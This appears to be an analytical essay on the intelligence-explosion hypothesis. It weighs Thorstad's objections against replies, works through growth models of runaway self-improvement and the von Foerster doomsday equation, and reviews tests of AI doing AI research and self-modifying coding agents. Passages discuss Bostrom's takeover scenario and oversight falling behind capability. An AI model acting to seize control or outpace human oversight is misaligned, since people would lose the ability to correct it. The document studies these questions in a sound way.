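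Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers could simplify the first brain simulation to make it run faster, give a system more to read, or buy it more hardware. A modest program might even be a single insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad thinks this last suggestion restates the hope behind the whole hypothesis. He accepts that the ordinary improvements will happen but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. That example is weaker than it looks, since nobody has read more than a tiny part of the library.

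### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first general objection is that the hypothesis is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. He takes the hypothesis to be that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by several orders of magnitude. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty, so most advocates assume faster growth. Such growth rarely lasts, and Thorstad gives the example of the population curve that von Foerster's team projected to reach infinity in 2026. He therefore starts from a low probability, and evidence that an explosion is possible does not raise it much.

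This is a reasonable rule, but its force depends on the claim it is applied to. The population data show that faster-than-exponential growth can continue for many centuries before it stops. Chalmers's conclusion also needs much less than Thorstad's version. A hundredfold gain over thirty years is about 17 per cent a year, and according to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown by about 50 per cent a year for six decades. The economist Robin Hanson even objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by three points a decade, which would give 90 points in 300 years.

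Preparing for something also requires less evidence than believing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, adopts the working assumptions that AI will not stop improving at the human level and that automated research could set off accelerating growth. Planning on that basis makes sense even if an explosion is fairly unlikely, just as ships carry lifeboats even though they rarely sink.

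### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. Economists call this diminishing research productivity, and it appears in many fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, produced fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

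In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, meaning that research productivity in semiconductors had fallen eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks automated researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining ideas are hard for any researcher to find.

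This is good evidence that steady progress needs growing effort, but weaker evidence against an explosion, in which effort would also grow. There were about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, so each took roughly 15 per cent more effort than the one before. Suppose the chips had done the research themselves, and doubling a chip's power had doubled its research effort. Each doubling would then have needed 15 per cent more effort than the last but had twice as much available, so it would have taken a little over half as long. Research productivity would have had to halve with every doubling to cancel this acceleration. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the hypothesis already allow for diminishing research productivity.

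The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that doubling computing power doubles research effort. A laboratory can use extra computers to run more copies of an AI researcher, but the copies share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may contribute much less than a thousand different people. However, a laboratory that hires a thousand people has to accept some less able ones, while the copies are all equally able.

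The eighteen-fold figure also weakens an argument of Bostrom's, though perhaps less than Thorstad believes. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that computer systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant optimization power, which would mean recalcitrance was falling quickly. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement, and the number of transistors on a chip grew at least two-million-fold while the effort grew eighteen-fold. The effort per additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Recalcitrance rose only if improvement is measured in doublings, and the right unit depends on how much intelligence the extra transistors add.

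### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third objection, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is that the slowest part of a process limits its speed. Suppose one turn of the self-improvement loop takes ten months, nine for thinking and programming and one waiting for a training run. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the loop would still take a month, so it would run only ten times faster. Thorstad expects bottlenecks in hardware, because mines, factories and power stations take time to build. He also expects them in software, because researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that these methods may be near their best possible performance.

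Later evidence has weakened the point about software. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match the best image-recognition system of 2012 has fallen about threefold every year, and they cite an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern AI models. Most of the gains came from many small changes, which would be surprising in a field that had nearly run out of improvements. The point about hardware is stronger, and researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow automated research.

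Thorstad also overstates the conclusion. He first writes that a remaining bottleneck would slow self-improvement, but in his summary he claims that a single bottleneck is enough to halt an explosion. The ten-month example supports the claim about slowing. AI research at ten times its present speed would be remarkable, but it would not count as an explosion if the loop then stayed at one month.

The fourth objection is that growth eventually runs into physical limits, which Thorstad again illustrates with chips. Packing more transistors into the same space makes a circuit overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the quality of the electric grid and the need for cooling to these limits, but concludes that economic growth could still accelerate strongly.

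Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of energy or other resources, but thinks foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of AI+. The human brain gives some reason to agree, since it runs on only about twenty watts and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at the best possible design. As in the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, the open question is how far growth would get before it slowed. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect growth rates to fall eventually, but say the point at which this would happen is unknown.

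### Computing power and performance

Thorstad's fifth objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In 2022 Neil Thompson and colleagues compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. If that holds for intelligence in general, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth requires it to grow faster still. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors would have to explain what it means for computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent.

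This is probably the best of the five objections, but part of its force comes from the choice of scale. The Elo scale, which rates chess and Go players, is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one. If each new version of a program gains 400 points, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against the original version grow tenfold each time. Chalmers had already warned that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

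Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better. Small errors in the starting data multiply as the forecast runs, so each extra day of useful forecast requires much more precision than the last. A day is a natural unit, and the difficulty comes from the atmosphere itself. If designing AI is like forecasting the weather, the loop will die out.

Thorstad invited advocates to suggest a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. One candidate now is the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR estimates for AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system can complete half the time. METR (2026) reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, or roughly elevenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better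 chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the two rates match, performance on this measure has been rising in proportion to the inputs, which Thorstad denies.

The comparison is rough, however. The METR post, by one of the original measurements' main authors, warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. A system that can do a ten-hour task is also not obviously ten times as intelligent as one that can do a one-hour task. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether continued exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between. Neither chess ratings nor time horizons directly measure how much faster a more capable system can improve its successor, which would be the most useful measure for the loop.

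### Where the disagreement lies

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about the third premise, specifically its proportionality thesis. Thorstad does not say that an explosion is physically impossible. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, not for ever. In the example of steady gains, that takes 49 generations, and no series of AI systems has yet run that long with the machines doing most of the designing.

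Chalmers also considers ways the explosion could fail even if intelligence amplifies itself. Machines might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or diplomacy. Or they might be capable of going further, but a disaster could stop them, or people or the machines themselves could decide against it. He thinks such a decision is the most likely obstacle, and that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle built into intelligence itself. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. Vinge had made much the same argument about bans.

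If proportionality fails, Chalmers can still argue from speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It might be no cleverer than they were, but it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. This reply avoids the problem of shrinking gains in intelligence, but it requires a lot of hardware, which makes it more vulnerable to bottlenecks.

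Other defenders now make a smaller claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk responding to the philosophers' criticism, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It argues that self-improvement could still change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. A century of progress in five years would be twenty times the usual pace, and it may not require a machine thousands of times more intelligent than people.

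The five objections have less force against these claims, because the loop doesn't have to run for as long. Thorstad himself says that diminishing research productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His criticism applies better to *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that puts the probability of extremely rapid economic growth at about 60 per cent. It does so mainly because such growth follows if current trends continue at anything like their present rates, but whether they will continue is the point in dispute.

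The fear of a machine takeover also depends partly on how fast machine intelligence would grow. In Bostrom's best-known argument, a superintelligence emerges so quickly that it gains control of the world before anyone can compete with it. Thorstad points out that slower growth would give rivals time to catch up and people time to react. He does not rule out a takeover without an intelligence explosion, but he concludes that those who fear a takeover would then have to show in much more detail how less powerful machines could bring it about.

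## Mathematical models of runaway self-improvement

How much warning people would get of an intelligence explosion depends on the shape of its growth curve. In most models of that curve, A stands for some measure of AI capability, and its rate of growth depends on how large it already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r determines how much faster a more capable system improves. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the model, A then reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

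| r | Length of each doubling | Result if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the last | A grows 26-fold in ten years |
| 1 | The same as the last | A grows 1,024-fold in ten years |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times the last | A reaches infinity after 4.2 years |
| 2 | Half the last | A reaches infinity after 2 years |

### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models mostly take the exponent from the economics of research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces them to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

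dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is Thorstad's point about the fishing pond. Whenever β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep technology growing exponentially. Exponential growth continues in Jones's model only because the population, and so the number of researchers, keeps growing.

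AI changes the result because software can do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that runs it. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers from each gain in efficiency then more than offset the greater difficulty of the next gain.

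In this version, A no longer measures intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because it produces more and more copies of a researcher who never gets cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since real AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers into the equation. They average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is 1.39. They define r as λ/β instead, but that value is almost the same here and exceeds 1 under the same condition. Once AI does all the research, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today. Efficiency in the equation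 becomes infinite about two months later, though Chan and colleagues say that real constraints make this impossible.

The estimate of 1.40 for λ is odd, because duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One likely reason is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from better hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias their r upwards. If λ is really 1 and the ratio of λ to β is still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up slows to about 23 months. The ratio is also uncertain. In two of the three areas, its 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would gradually fade.

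### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Economists use a power of A in these equations largely for convenience. Ord replaces it with an unspecified function, f(A), and asks how long A takes to reach infinity. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth, so the total time is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if the total time A takes to reach infinity is finite. If A grows at the rate f(A) = A log A, it grows faster than any exponential, but the total time is infinite, so A has a finite value on every date. A squares itself at regular intervals, going from ten to a hundred, then to ten thousand, then to a hundred million.

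Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord found that Kurzweil had suggested the same equation for the same reason in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological Singularity, doubts that it will be a singularity in the mathematical sense. He preferred this equation because it avoids one, and he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

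His doubt about infinity seems right, but it doesn't show which curve fits better before the limits begin to matter. Growth that is super-exponential but not singular is also rare in equations of this type. If the logarithm in A log A has an exponent even slightly above 1, the solution has a singularity again. Ord says he would have treated the case as a footnote if he had not gone on to consider how long each turn of the loop takes.

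### Generation time

In a differential equation, each improvement starts to help at once, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone stands thirty metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research a step may last months, because a laboratory has to train a better model before it can use it.

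If A starts at 2 and grows continuously at a rate of A² a year, it reaches infinity in six months. If the laboratory can apply its improvements only once a year, A goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after four years it is about 3.3 million. This growth is extraordinary, but A remains finite at any given date because there have been only a finite number of yearly improvements, each adding a finite amount.

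Ord's main result allows the generation time to change from one turn to the next. It states that A has a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the turns add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the turns add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the turns have no finite total, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so A gains only a finite amount by then. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds some fixed limit. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, all the turns are over by a fixed date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

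A loop whose turns shorten too slowly has no singularity, however large the gains. Suppose the turns last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. The lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Yet if A starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. In another loop, the nth turn lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 101 years, but halfway there A has risen by only about 70. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how worried people should be about the next few years.

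Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, computing speed doubles after two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares the model with a version in which every doubling takes at least three months.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished, no minimum | Finished, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
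| 2 | 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 20 | About a million times | Two minutes before year 4 | Year 7.75 |

At the end of the fourth year, the original model has reached infinity, while the version with a minimum has grown 32-fold. The second version then grows 16-fold a year. Even so, the minimum delays a millionfold gain by less than four years.

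Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if their speed does not grow exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the first generation's time, which adds up to about 1.6 times that time. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which has no finite total.

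A minimum duration of about three months is realistic for some loops, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take that long or longer. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses training time as a possible bottleneck. According to Ord, it considers AI systems that keep shortening their successors' training, but does not suggest that this could go on indefinitely. Laboratories can also improve a model without retraining it from the start. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, but Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

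Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. Growth starts at the exponential rate of human research and becomes super-exponential while automation shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off as capability nears a ceiling.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar conclusion by adding a delay to the equation that Chan and colleagues use. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, between finding an improvement and using it in research prevents a singularity. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A still doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. A hundredfold gain would become a ten-thousandfold gain about six months later, and a hundred-millionfold gain about six months after that.

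### Researchers and computing power

These models hold computing power fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. But researchers test their ideas by training AI systems, and a million AI researchers sharing one set of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. In economic terms, the effect of adding researchers depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes, like butter and margarine, or complements, like cars and petrol.

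In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well computing power can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have bought far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing power leads a company to use 2 per cent more of it per employee.

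If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for scarce computing power, and an explosion again requires only that λ exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each advance to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of people could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

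The same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, yield two conflicting estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In the basic version of the model, σ is 2.58, so the two are good substitutes. The other version assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though computing power became cheaper. In this version σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

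It is hard to choose between the two versions. Taking the size of the largest models into account changed the answer, which should not have happened if the basic version were correct. But the data for the other version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs the estimate is about. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over the decade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

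More efficient software doesn't remove this bottleneck by itself. It reduces the compute needed for experiments and large training runs in the same proportion, so companies can train larger models and then need larger experiments. Better ways of predicting from small experiments what will work in large models would help more. Researchers already make such predictions to some extent, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how far this approach can go.

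### Several loops at once

AI could improve technologies other than software. In 2026 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who also worked on two of the models of the software loop, published a more general model with three co-authors, covering a network of technologies that help to improve one another. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in either software or chips speeds up progress in that technology by 0.6 per cent and in the other by 0.5 per cent. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, but a 1 per cent gain in both speeds up each by 1.1 per cent, which is enough to sustain it. The general condition, as Cunningham and colleagues report it, is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the whole network amplifies a balanced set of gains.

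The same reasoning extends to money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. These loops make acceleration easier to achieve, though they are much slower than the software loop.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points. For AI alone to keep research effort growing at that rate, those seven points would have to triple it, an increase of about 15 per cent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from early 2025, and over roughly that period the company's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive.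 That is 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the tripling. Another estimate they list puts the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough.

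*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, presents Karthik Tadepalli's model of two kinds of AI progress. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI gets more done on the tasks it already does. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. Capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold, and its growth rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. The 49 per cent figure assumes that the model has the right form, so I would not read it as the chance of an explosion in the real world.

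### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The population equation of von Foerster and colleagues, which is the standard equation with r at about 2, has a singularity at a date that has already passed. It puts the number of people at roughly 179 billion divided by the years left until late 2026. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, but von Foerster's team suggested that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and grow faster. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a related model linking population growth to the growth of technology. The AI models use the same kind of feedback, with software in place of people.

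The curve fitted the data very well. The team found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, which typically differed from the curve by 7 per cent. They also calculated that, with the same equation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast held up for decades too. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date.

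The population then fell below the curve. The equation gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. According to Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the equation had the population doubling every six months by the end of 2025. But birth rates had fallen, and more people no longer meant faster growth. Two thousand years of data could not show this change because it had not happened yet. The data also only loosely determined the doomsday date, since *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with its doomsday around 2100 fits reasonably well too.

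The AI models could fail in the same way if one of their links weakens, for example if extra AI researchers stop adding much to progress. They also rest on about a decade of data, while the population equation drew on twenty centuries. However, the population equation predicted well for more than thirty years after its publication, and an AI model that held for even three years could describe very large changes.

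The exact day was partly a joke. The fitted date was 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way, so any day between 2021 and 2032 was consistent with the fit. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Alice Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster and his co-authors started the apocalyptic reading. At the date t₀ their equation divides by zero and so no longer describes a population. They named this date "doomsday" and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* then introduced von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race", although it explained further down that he did not believe in an infinite population. Luis Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) calls the original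 paper tongue-in-cheek. The original paper's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the average family to just over two children. People remembered the joke and the headline longer than the proposal, and in November 2026 newspapers were still reporting that the world had not ended.

### What the equations cannot settle

Mathematical models of self-improvement don't determine how intelligence should be measured. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they could rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. Whether growth counts as super-exponential depends partly on the choice of scale, as it does with chess ratings. Ord points out that a singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

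Some measures, however, can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose A is the average number of tasks a system completes per mistake. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time makes one mistake in ten tasks, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time makes one in a thousand. At 100 per cent, A is infinite, but the system has only become reliable at that kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work METR tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

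Cunningham and colleagues raise the related problem that AI might become much better at the narrow skills that speed up AI research, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at work where success is harder to check. The self-improvement loop could then accelerate AI research while most of the economy changed slowly, and it might not produce a superintelligence.

Whether growth will end in a singularity can't be predicted from measurements over a short period. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, it would grow about 310-fold in a year without ever reaching a singularity, though many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity. Ord recommends that companies report their generation times, since no singularity is possible unless these approach zero.

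It may also be difficult to notice in time that improvement is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the normal rate. With Chan and colleagues' values and improvements of 1 per cent each, this observer could recognise an explosion after about seven months, with ten months left. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about 17 months and has less than two left. Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations and not forecasts, and a real observer would see much less.

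The growth equations don't include AI systems' goals or whether people can stop them. Li and colleagues add a separate equation for oversight, the ability to monitor and control AI, and find that avoiding a singularity does not guarantee that oversight keeps up. In one of their examples, capability grows only exponentially and nearly all the AI researchers end up working on oversight. Oversight still falls further behind because it grows half as fast as capability.

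## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

Cunningham and colleagues judged the software loop still too weak to sustain itself, but part of their evidence was what Anthropic's engineers believed about their own productivity, which people judge badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Since then, researchers have tested AI systems directly on research problems, and some AI companies have made part of their records available.

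### Choosing the next experiment

A laboratory that could write any code instantly would still have to decide which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) calls this ability experimental research taste and tests it separately from programming. The AI system being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, a second AI system writes the code and runs it on a single high-end chip, and the first system reads the results and chooses what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

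The eight tasks are secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another task that they had designed but not used. The researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text, including spam and cookie notices, in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts clean text. All nine languages count equally, but the pool holds more than a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text.

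For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same AI assistant and the same limits. They had recently been at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first among 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied widely between tasks. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

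The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. The two trends probably differ because progress on such tasks flattens out. When the last ten hours of an expert's run add very little, a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's final score in far less time. The test is therefore good evidence that AI now wastes less computing to reach a result, but much weaker evidence that the results are improving faster.

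Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published methods. Some changed a published method, and none contained an invented component. The experts invented nothing either, so this may not be a limit specific to machines. Of the experts' submissions, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, 72 per cent combined published methods and 8 per cent changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment.

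Two side experiments bear on the dispute over whether AI labour can make up for scarce computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it got 1.38 times as much out of its computing power, though the uncertainty interval includes no gain. They also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment and save computing power. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows.

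Each task comes with a quick and reliable score, which makes the tasks easier in one important respect than work at a leading laboratory. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Real training runs also use far more than one chip, and TasteVal leaves out the work of deciding which problems are worth working on.

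The paper's main text names no funder, but Anthropic's models took first place, ran the experiments for everyone (including the human experts), checked submissions for cheating and labelled them for originality. Although Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed by hand every submission that the model flagged as cheating, outsiders cannot repeat the test without the secret tasks.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

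In TasteVal, nobody used the winning ideas to build a better Opus, so the test covers only part of the self-improvement loop. Researchers have closed the loop on a small scale with agents that modify themselves. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe all such systems with one formula:

X(k+1) = I(k) [X(k), Φ(k)]

Here X(k) is the thing being improved in round k, Φ(k) is the feedback on how well it did, and I(k) is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes and selects changes. If the improver stays the same from round to round, the process is ordinary optimisation, however good X becomes. Liu and colleagues warn that a series of increasingly better agents does not show that the improver has also got better.

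The best-known attempt at a self-improving AI system is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the newer system tests changes instead. It starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent edits that code, the new version takes a programming test, and the system archives working versions as possible starting points for later rounds. The score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

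Because the agent changes its own code, getting better at programming should also make it better at the next round of changes. Its designers tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved less, so some of the gains did carry over. But only the code around the language model changed, not the model itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) add in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and on standards that people set.

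A successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own test score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so it rates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead. This is evidence against an easy carry-over because, in terms of the formula, X can improve while the improver does not. Another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This reduces the dependence on a fixed test but makes it harder to tell whether the agents are getting better or the evaluators have become less strict.

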